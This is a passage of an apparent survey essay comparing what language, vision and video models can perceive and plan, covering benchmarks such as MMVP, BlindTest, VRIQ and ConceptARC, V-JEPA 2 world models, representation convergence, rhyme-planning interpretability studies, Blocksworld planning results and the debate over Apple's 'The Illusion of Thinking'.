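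Critics also point out that people born blind grow up fully intelligent, despite missing nearly all the data in LeCun's calculation. LeCun replies that they still have touch, which also carries a lot of data. That reply supports the importance of the senses but not the argument from data volume, because blindness from birth removes the largest source of data without causing a large loss of intelligence.

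Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but it doesn't understand the world as well as a four-year-old does. This suggests that the quantity of visual data matters less than how a system gets the data and what it does with them. It doesn't refute the claim that senses matter, because the video was less detailed than human vision and the model couldn't touch or move anything while watching.

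### How a picture becomes tokens

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. Developers usually build one by connecting an existing language model to a vision encoder, a network already trained on images. The encoder cuts a picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. An adapter, a small trained network, converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the language model's word tokens. For example, an encoder that cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel squares produces 576 image tokens (24 × 24). The language model then processes the image tokens alongside the user's question.

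An image can lose detail before it reaches the encoder, when software shrinks a large photograph to fit the encoder's input size, and the encoder can lose more. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) examines CLIP, the encoder that most openly available vision-language models then used. CLIP learned by matching images to their captions, which did little to make it record details that captions rarely mention. For example, the caption "A dog on the grass" fits a picture of a dog facing left or right.

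To find such gaps, the researchers looked for pairs of images that CLIP encoded almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, encoded quite differently. The cosine similarity between the two images' encodings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, had to be above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2. The researchers wrote questions about the differences in 150 such pairs, such as which way a dog is facing, to make a test called MMVP. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model scored a point only if it got both questions in a pair right, and most models did worse than the 25% that guessing would give. Larger versions of CLIP improved on only two of the nine kinds of detail the researchers identified.

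Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, traced some failures to a later stage. Their test, BlindTest, asks very simple questions about shapes, such as whether two circles overlap, which letter in a word is circled, or how many times two lines cross. Four leading commercial models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100%. The models did much better when the shapes were farther apart.

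The team then trained linear probes on the encoders of two small open models. The probes detected whether circles touched and counted line crossings with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoders had kept the information and the language models had failed to use it. Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks had a similar gap between what they encoded and what they used. In MMVP, by contrast, the encoder had lost much of the detail. The cause of the four commercial models' errors is less certain because their weights are not public.

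### What happened to the early failures

Newer models have largely overcome the failures that BlindTest exposed. Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, reports scores of about 97% for its Qwen3.5 models, compared with 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini. These figures come from Qwen itself. The test has also been public since 2024, so later training data may have included similar pictures.

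*ResVision* (2026) reports MMVP scores of about 85% for two recent models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. These scores are the share of single questions answered correctly, whereas the 2024 scores were the share of pairs with both answers correct. Scored by pairs, the two models would get roughly 70% to 85%, depending on how often their errors fall in the same pair. That is far above the early results but still below the human score.

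Researchers have responded with harder tests. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions that depend as little as possible on language, and 16 adults averaged about 94% on them. Alibaba Cloud reports scores of 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus. *ResVision* shows that much of the difficulty can come from how the images are handled. Kimi K3 scored 55% when it received the images in the ordinary way, and about 81% with a method that resizes them more carefully and lets the model inspect details while keeping the whole image in view. The model's reasoning ability was the same in both cases, so poor input accounted for more than half of the gap with the adult score.

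That explanation works less well for pictures that contradict what a model has learned. In another test, VLMsAreBiased, models have to count things in altered images, such as the stripes in a familiar logo with one stripe added. Kimi K3 scored about 46%, and only about 60% with the improved method. Knowledge from training seems to override the visual input, so a model may report the logo's usual number of stripes instead of the number in the picture.

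*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested more demanding visual reasoning with 1,391 puzzles like those in nonverbal IQ tests, some using abstract shapes and others realistic objects. Twenty people each answered 30 questions with no time limit and scored far higher than the 17 older models. Three stronger models from 2026 did much better, but their results were very uneven.

| Accuracy on *VRIQ* | Abstract shapes, all | Rotating abstract figures | Abstract 3D puzzles | Realistic objects, all |
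|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 older models | 26.8% | 25.8% | 28.1% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.3% | 55.1% | 35.2% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.8% | 23.8% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 70.9% | 84.8% | 44.8% | 67.0% |
| People | 90.3% | 93.3% | 85.0% | 97.7% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 77% at rotating flat figures but did no better than the old models on three-dimensional ones. GPT-5.6 Sol rotated abstract figures well but scored only 35% with realistic objects. People's scores varied much less across tasks, so these models probably have several partial skills instead of one general ability to manipulate what they see. The study did not cover models released since, including GPT-6 Astra.

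Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also asked some models to describe a puzzle before solving it, using 209 puzzles that words could describe fully. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 9% and 12% of the answers wrong even when their descriptions were right, and better perception alone would not fix those errors. Writing code helped a great deal with spatial problems. Without tools, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 40% on rotating realistic objects, but it scored 92% when it could write programs to crop, turn and measure the image. The tools also gave it more computing time, so the gain can't be credited to image manipulation alone. Still, o3 could apparently work out which manipulations an image needed even when it couldn't perform them unaided.

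### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

Puzzles that exist both as text and as images allow a more direct comparison. ConceptARC is a set of such puzzles made from small coloured grids. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve simple ideas such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found that GPT-4 with vision did substantially worse on such puzzles than the text-only version.

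*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three newer models on 480 tasks. In the text version, the models received each grid as rows of digits, with 0 to 9 standing for the colours. In the image version, they received the grids as pictures but still had to answer in digits. People saw pictures, drew their answers with an editing tool, and got 73% right.

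| Model, medium effort | Grids as text | Grids as pictures | Pictures, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

This result is awkward for the view that language models are a speech centre. The puzzles are about shapes and positions, and o3 solved more of them than people did when it received them as strings of digits. It had the reasoning the puzzles required, at least in some form, but failed when it had to get the same information from a picture.

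However, the models understood more of the pictures than their scores suggest. An answer with a single wrong square counted as wrong, and the models often misjudged how many rows and columns a grid had. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule in words, and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. With pictures and tools, o3 stated the intended rule in 40% of tasks but produced the right grid in only 29%. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 23.5% and 5.8%.

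The text scores, by contrast, overstated how often the models found the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples, but the digits were arbitrary labels, and a person looking at coloured squares could not have noticed this pattern. People might use the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but Beger and colleagues did not test this.

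*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used only text. The researchers created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, so that a shortcut would be less likely to work on all of them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but each model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Models did best with ideas like "centre" and worst with counting, ordering and judging whether things are the same. The researchers tested only models with publicly available weights, so these scores don't show the limit of what current systems can do, but the models' rules were still unreliable even with no pictures to misread.

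### What systems learn from video

Systems that learn mainly from video are the best test of what vision might add, because a video shows how things move, while a photograph shows only how they are arranged. V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta presented in June 2025, is the best-known result of LeCun's approach.

During training, software hides parts of a video, and the network has to predict them from the rest. It does not predict the missing pixels. An encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the list that the encoder would produce for a hidden part. The penalty is the difference between the two lists:

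penalty = |predicted representation − actual representation|

The system is designed this way because much of a scene is unpredictable and unimportant. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details such as exactly how each leaf on a tree will move, which nobody can predict. Predicting representations instead allows the network to leave those details out. However, the encoder could give every video the same representation, which would make prediction perfect but useless. To discourage this, a slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies the target, so the encoder can't simply adjust the target to suit the prediction.

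Assran and colleagues then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arms' movements. This predictor estimates how the scene will change after a given arm movement, so it is a world model in the stronger sense. The researchers gave a robot a photograph of the goal. Software used the predictor to test many possible movements and chose those whose predicted result was closest to the goal. The robot made the first of these movements, then the process repeated.

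Meta's V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. For these longer tasks, the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate steps, and the system was sensitive to the camera's position. A text-only model could not have done the tasks, but they were well within a toddler's abilities. V-JEPA 2.1, released in 2026, keeps more local detail in its representations, and its developers reported that grasping success rose by 20 percentage points.

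Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested an earlier V-JEPA model for intuitive physics in 2025. They adapted a method that psychologists use with babies, who tend to look longer at impossible events. They showed the model pairs of videos, one of which contained an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They measured how far the model's predictions were from what came next, and counted a success when the error was larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA succeeded on 98% of pairs in a test called IntPhys, where guessing would give 50%, but it was only somewhat better than chance on two other tests. Models that predicted pixels, and language models with video input, were close to chance.

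The comparison with the language models was not quite fair, because they had to state which video was impossible, while the researchers inferred V-JEPA's answer from its prediction errors. V-JEPA's ability was also narrow. On IntPhys 2, a more realistic test that Meta released later in 2025, people scored nearly perfectly, while most models, including V-JEPA 2, scored close to chance. The original result shows that a network can learn some facts about objects from video, without words or built-in rules, but it doesn't show that the network understands objects as generally as a toddler does.

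Systems that generate video may learn something similar. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in September 2025 that the video generator Veo 3 can solve many visual tasks that nobody trained it for. They gave it a picture and an instruction, and treated the video it produced as the answer. In one task, the video had to show a red square moving through a maze. Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. The commercial system includes a language model that rewrites the user's instructions and might have done some of the reasoning. That model is unlikely to explain all the results, because the researchers found that a strong language model could not reliably solve the main tasks from the picture alone.

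Ziyu Guo and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict in October 2025. They concluded that Veo 3 was not yet a reliable reasoner by itself, because it often failed to follow longer sequences and strict geometrical constraints. Earlier that year, Saman Motamed and colleagues had found that how realistic a model's videos looked had little to do with how well they followed physical laws.

### Whether language and vision models converge

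In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues challenged the assumption behind this comparison, that text and images teach different things. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as networks grow and train on more data, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, text and images are two shadows of the same reality. If the hypothesis is right, developers could rely on whichever was more convenient, and a language model's lack of vision would matter much less.

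Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, explain how Huh's team measured agreement. They took 1,024 images with captions, gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours according to each model. The score for an item is

s = (number of neighbours that both models chose) / k

where k is the number of neighbours, here ten. If both models place two of the same pictures close to a picture of a car, the score for the car is 0.2. Koepke and colleagues obtained an average of 0.135 on these data with one pair of models. Pure chance would give about 0.01, so the two models had a good deal in common even though neither had trained on the other's kind of data.

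With so few pictures, though, two models may agree because they have no alternatives. If the collection contains only a handful of cars, both models will pick those. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score fell to 0.008. The vision model now found cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models still agreed with each other in the larger collection. Newer and stronger language models did not match vision models more closely, and richer captions did not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues conclude that language and vision models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently.

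A defender can say that this standard is too strict, since two models could share a picture of the world without picking the same ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between which items are related and how far apart they are. It finds robust convergence on relations, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but much weaker convergence on distances. Similarly, two maps of an underground railway can show the same connections between stations but different distances. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that language and vision models share subtle distinctions in meaning that people make.

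The convergence, if real, may have causes other than the world the models represent. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models and argues that other kinds of model move towards language more than language models move towards them. Its explanation is that language imposes a compact structure on experience. Similarity can also come from the way engineers build networks. Using a different measure of similarity, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that patterns of similarity can't establish what a representation is about. For example, a state that responds to dogs, and to foxes in poor light, might represent "dog" or "dog or fox". The paper suggests studying what models use their representations for.

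*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) looks for the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce a given word. The researchers used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, and the same rotation worked approximately for the rest. They then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the image tokens of a vision-language model. The second model then described the picture as containing the object the word names, but only in the region where they had added the direction.

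This is better evidence than a similarity score, because the borrowed representation worked in the other model. But a vision-language model contains a language model, so the two models were already related. The result suggests that something learned from text can be used in a system that sees, though it does not show that text contains everything vision would provide.

### What each kind of system lacks without the other

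A text-only language model can discuss almost any subject, follow instructions it has never seen and explain an answer. It can often reason about a scene that someone describes to it in words or digits. But it can't observe the scene itself, so it can't find a cup on a table or notice that the cup has moved. A vision model trained without language can do both. V-JEPA 2 could also predict how the cup would move, but it couldn't answer questions about the cup until Meta's researchers connected it to a language model. Neither its encoder nor its predictor could interpret a request, so the robot it controlled had to be shown what to do with a photograph.

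Connecting a vision system to a language model can involve a trade-off between seeing detail and following instructions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* replaced some of CLIP's output with DINOv2's. This helped the model see details, but it became worse at following instructions as DINOv2's share grew, sharply so once that share passed three-quarters. The language model could work more easily with CLIP, which had learned from captions, even though CLIP saw less. Alternating tokens from both encoders improved the model's vision without making it worse at following instructions.

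In systems that connect vision and language, the language part can also contain more than a speech centre. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) studied a model with separate parts for vision, sound and language. They arranged its units on an artificial sheet of cortex and trained neighbouring units to respond alike. In tests taken from brain imaging, the units that responded most to faces clustered in the vision part and those that responded most to speech clustered in the audio part, much as in human brains. The language part developed separate clusters for sentences and demanding arithmetic, and a weaker one for other people's beliefs.

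The researchers gave the model those last three tests as text and bypassed the other two parts, so the clusters could only have appeared in the language part. Still, that part did work that the human brain divides among several networks, as Han and colleagues' text-only models did. When developers give such a model a camera, they connect it to a component that already does some of the reasoning. Many of the failures on visual tests happen because the picture reaches that component in a form it can't fully use.

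## Planning

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions for its expected result before carrying it out. A language model seems badly suited to this because it writes one token at a time and can't delete any. Some critics conclude that no such system can plan, however long it trains.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun put the objection into a formula, which the trade publication PPC Land reproduces from his slides for a seminar at New York University:

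P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here n is the number of tokens in an answer, and e is the probability that each token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer has a 0.7% chance.

The calculation is right if errors are independent and no later token can repair them. LeCun states on his slide that he assumes independence. He called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but says both assumptions need testing on real systems.

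Step-by-step reasoning gives a model room to correct its errors, which makes a large difference. If a model corrects 95% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.001 to 0.00005 per token, and a 5,000-token answer is correct 78% of the time. Accuracy still falls with length, and a 50,000-token answer would be correct only 8% of the time.

Some tokens also matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that most serious errors occur at a few key tokens, and that longer answers contain only slightly more of them. Suppose a 5,000-token answer has 50 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and no errors occur elsewhere. The answer is correct 61% of the time. An answer twice as long with 60 key tokens would be correct 55% of the time, but if the number of key tokens also doubled, to 100, it would be correct only 37% of the time.

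Errors do sometimes follow LeCun's formula. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that the formula often matched models' mistakes in addition when n was the number of carrying steps of a certain kind. Its assumption that errors are independent can even be too optimistic, because a mistake stays in the context window and may make later ones more likely, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) derives another pattern, in which a model corrects its errors until a task reaches a certain complexity, after which accuracy falls rapidly. The formula therefore describes errors on some tasks fairly well, but it can't set a limit for language models in general.

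Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, make a different objection, that a model may never learn to plan. If several roads lead out of a town square, none with side turnings, and the destination is at the end of one, only the choice of road at the square requires foresight. In pretraining, however, the network is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts the next one, so after the first step it can succeed by following the only road available. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that this shortcut leaves too little training signal for the first step. The network can then look nearly perfect in training but choose the wrong road when it has to start by itself.

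Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that software that lets the model backtrack can't fix this kind of failure. But their argument is about training on finished text, not about writing one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model follows its own choices and the score can depend on where the route ends, so a wrong first step can lower the score.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A model could also plan inside the network before it writes anything. Attention heads can draw on the network's activations at earlier tokens, so whatever the network worked out there remains available. This addresses an apparent obstacle described in the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, that any strategy exists only within the computation of a single token and is cleared at the next step.

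In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have improvised the line and found a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it. Anthropic says its researchers expected to find little forethought.

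Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to one recognisable concept. They traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

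They then changed those features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs from the original line well before the last word. They also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it to one whose first line was about the moon's gentle light. The model had originally ended the next line with "night", but now it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, swapping the planned word for "green" had an effect only at the line break. When the researchers added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

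This is causal evidence of looking ahead, but it comes from one model and a selective method. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model wrote the rest without planning or their substitute model failed to capture a plan. They also say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes.

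Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, note that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the result because the model is private. They used a simpler method on 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over lines ending in one sound and over lines ending in another. They then added the difference between the two averages at a single token near the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme and often the words leading up to it. When steered from "-ing" to "-ight", one model replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that models of all these sizes plan.

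Hanna and Ameisen (2026) apply a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where a plan must both cause a later word and shape the text before it. One test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Among five Qwen-3 models, the one with 14 billion parameters usually chose "an" when it was correct, while the smallest two always wrote "a". Turning off the model's internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In couplets, though, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to fit it.

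Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect the coming rhyme in the larger models' activations at the line break. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from another poem, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other poem's rhyme, in up to 63% of lines. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line. A model could do that without planning ahead, since it has to match that word's sound whenever it chooses the rhyme. Some of the steering that Maar and colleagues took as evidence of planning acted on that same word, so it may have changed the sound the model had to match rather than a plan.

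In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the line break in four small open models, but interprets this as a limit on where the effect occurs rather than a refutation. On this evidence, some larger models choose a word and write towards it, so next-token prediction does not rule out looking ahead. The ability is still modest, since in ordinary prose Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

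### A planning problem with three blocks

Working out a sequence of actions requires much more than choosing a rhyme. Computer scientists often test this ability with Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes its four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. The hand holds one block at a time and can't take a block with another on top.

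Suppose C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A hasty solver might clear A and put it straight on B, but then B can't go on C without undoing that work. Putting B on C first also fails, because C is still on A and A ends up at the bottom. The shortest plan works on both parts of the goal together:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
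5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of a valid plan. Every action must be possible in the state where it occurs, and the final state must meet the goal. A program can check this almost instantly, but finding a plan is harder because the number of possible states grows quickly with the number of objects. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten in nearly 59 million. A classical planner searches these possibilities using an explicit description of what each action does. LeCun wants future AI systems to plan with a learned world model instead (Brown University, 2026).

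### Blocksworld with disguised names

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues began testing language models on Blocksworld in *PlanBench* (2022) and *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Stacking blocks is a very common textbook example, so a model might produce a correct plan from familiarity rather than reasoning. To test for this, they kept the rules of the game and changed the names. Drew McDermott had introduced this technique in 1998 to check that competition planners did not depend on particular problems.

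Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) give one such vocabulary in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The plan for three blocks would begin with "feast C from A", then "succumb C". The plan's structure is the same, so it is no harder for a classical planner to find.

Early language models nearly always failed when the names were changed. GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 tasks with misleading names (4.3%) and 12 of 600 with random ones (2%), far fewer than with the ordinary names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its earlier successes were more likely pattern matching than reasoning, because a change of names should not affect reasoning. A drop this large is hard to explain by the misleading words alone, though they would probably slow people down too. Huang and colleagues directly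 observed one cause, which was that their model sometimes reverted to writing ordinary Blocksworld actions instead of using the new vocabulary.

The next important change was o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024 after training it to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam's group tested it that year. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues summarise the results as showing that reasoning models had improved markedly but were still unreliable on larger or disguised problems.

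### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses much harder problems than *PlanBench*, with up to 477 blocks in its Blocksworld tasks instead of at most five. The researchers generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, including elevator scheduling, deliveries and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The models had no tools and one attempt per task, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers compared them with LAMA, a well-known classical planner, and recent competition winners, which had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

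| System | All 360 tasks, ordinary names | All 360 tasks, disguised names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, ordinary names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
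| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Disguising the names caused a complete collapse in GPT-4.1's performance but a drop of only 6% in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised a disguised game, such as Sokoban, from its rules alone, so familiarity may still have helped. But it never recognised four of the eight domains, and in those it solved 134 tasks with disguised names, compared with 141 with the original names. The objection from disguised names was correct about GPT-4 but is now weak against the best of these models.

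Several models wrote valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729. If each step had a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, only 13% of 200-step plans would be valid, so these models must make such errors less often on the tasks they solve. They still write one token at a time, so writing that way can't by itself explain why earlier models failed. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) argues that Blocksworld has a similar structure to the road problem of Bachmann and Nagarajan. If so, training can overcome the difficulty they identified.

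The totals combine uneven results across domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks that involved collecting spanners, where plans repeat a simple pattern, but only 16 of 45 that involved coordinating planetary rovers, compared with LAMA's 34. In Blocksworld it often moved every block to the table and built the towers from there. This always works and needs little search, so a large Blocksworld task may mostly test whether a model can carry out a simple method without mistakes.

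Much of the planning in these models seems to happen in the text they write before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more of this text when the names were disguised, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The network may need this text as a notepad to plan, but people solving these puzzles would want one too, and the model generates the notes itself.

### Proposing plans and checking them

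In a 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan but can help with planning. In their LLM-Modulo framework, a model proposes a plan and outside software checks it. If a step is impossible, the software reports the problem and the model tries again. Whether the final plan is correct depends on the checker, so an unreliable model can still be useful.

Suppose a model finds a valid plan 20% of the time, with each attempt independent of the others. After k attempts, the chance of having at least one valid plan is

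1 − (1 − 0.2)ᵏ

which is 89% for ten attempts. The same multiplication that counts against a model in LeCun's formula now works in its favour. Without a reliable checker, however, the user has ten plans and can't tell which ones work. The model's own judgement is a poor substitute, because Kambhampati's group found that self-criticism made plans worse while a sound outside checker improved them.

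Kambhampati has also argued, in a passage Maar and colleagues quote, that a system spending constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Neither this argument nor LeCun's similar objection applies to a model that reasons at length before answering.

The claim that models can't plan by themselves is out of date for tasks like those Corrêa and colleagues used. Their checker marked the answers but gave the models no feedback. Kambhampati's practical advice has lasted better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 tasks and its developer can't guarantee in advance which answers will be right. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks also uses verification during training, so a model that now plans alone may have needed an outside checker to learn how.

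Checking a plan is easy only when somebody has written down the rules. A program can confirm that a block is free to move, but no equivalent program can decide whether a holiday plan suits a family. For such tasks, the framework needs people or less reliable software to judge the proposals.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver has to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

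The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that answers directly. With equal computing power, the models without reasoning did better on easy puzzles and the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed on the hardest puzzles, however much computing power they had. The reasoning models also wrote less when a puzzle became too hard for them.

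Critics replied that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that if the boat holds k people and k is less than four, at most 2k − 1 pairs can get across. The limit for a three-person boat is five pairs, but Apple's test included puzzles that exceed the limit. A model's failure to solve them is no evidence about its planning, although a good solver should have noticed that they were impossible. This criticism doesn't apply to Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

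Another reply was that models ran out of space to write their answers. This must be true for very tall towers, because 15 discs need 32,767 moves, too many to list in 30,000 tokens even at one token per move. The reply is less convincing for smaller towers. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a 30,000-token limit, and the models' answers were never cut off, so the limit was not the main cause of failure.

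Compounding errors may explain more. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) relates the difficulty of such puzzles partly to how fast the solution grows. Suppose a model knows the method but gets one move in a thousand wrong and never repairs it:

| Discs | Fewest moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
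| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

Accuracy in this example appears to collapse, although the model's skill at each move never changes. The sudden failures in Apple's study therefore don't by themselves show that reasoning is an illusion. They are still failures, because a short program can solve the puzzle without mistakes at any size. Random slips also don't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish, in which case writing less would have been sensible if they had also said that they couldn't finish.

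Apple tested models from early 2025. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, later solved 157 of the tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Newer reasoning models probably also fail beyond some level of difficulty, but that level is now considerably higher.

### Impossible goals, shortest plans and cost

Models have been much worse at recognising that a goal is impossible than at reaching a possible one. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. In their own study, four older models without extended reasoning recognised fewer than 9% of impossible tasks across five domains, and called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. These models tended strongly to produce a plan whether or not one existed. Later reasoning models may do this less, but success on solvable tasks is no evidence that they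 do, and Corrêa and colleagues scored models only on plans that worked.

The same study compared writing a whole plan in advance with choosing actions one at a time. The best success rate fell from 78% to 40% when agents chose one action at a time, even though they could have written the whole plan first and then followed it. The agents could ask for the current state at any time but did so before only 7% of their actions, and most failures came from attempting an impossible step. Current reasoning models may check more often, so the figures are a poor guide to their performance, but the study does show that an agent able to write a plan won't necessarily use it.

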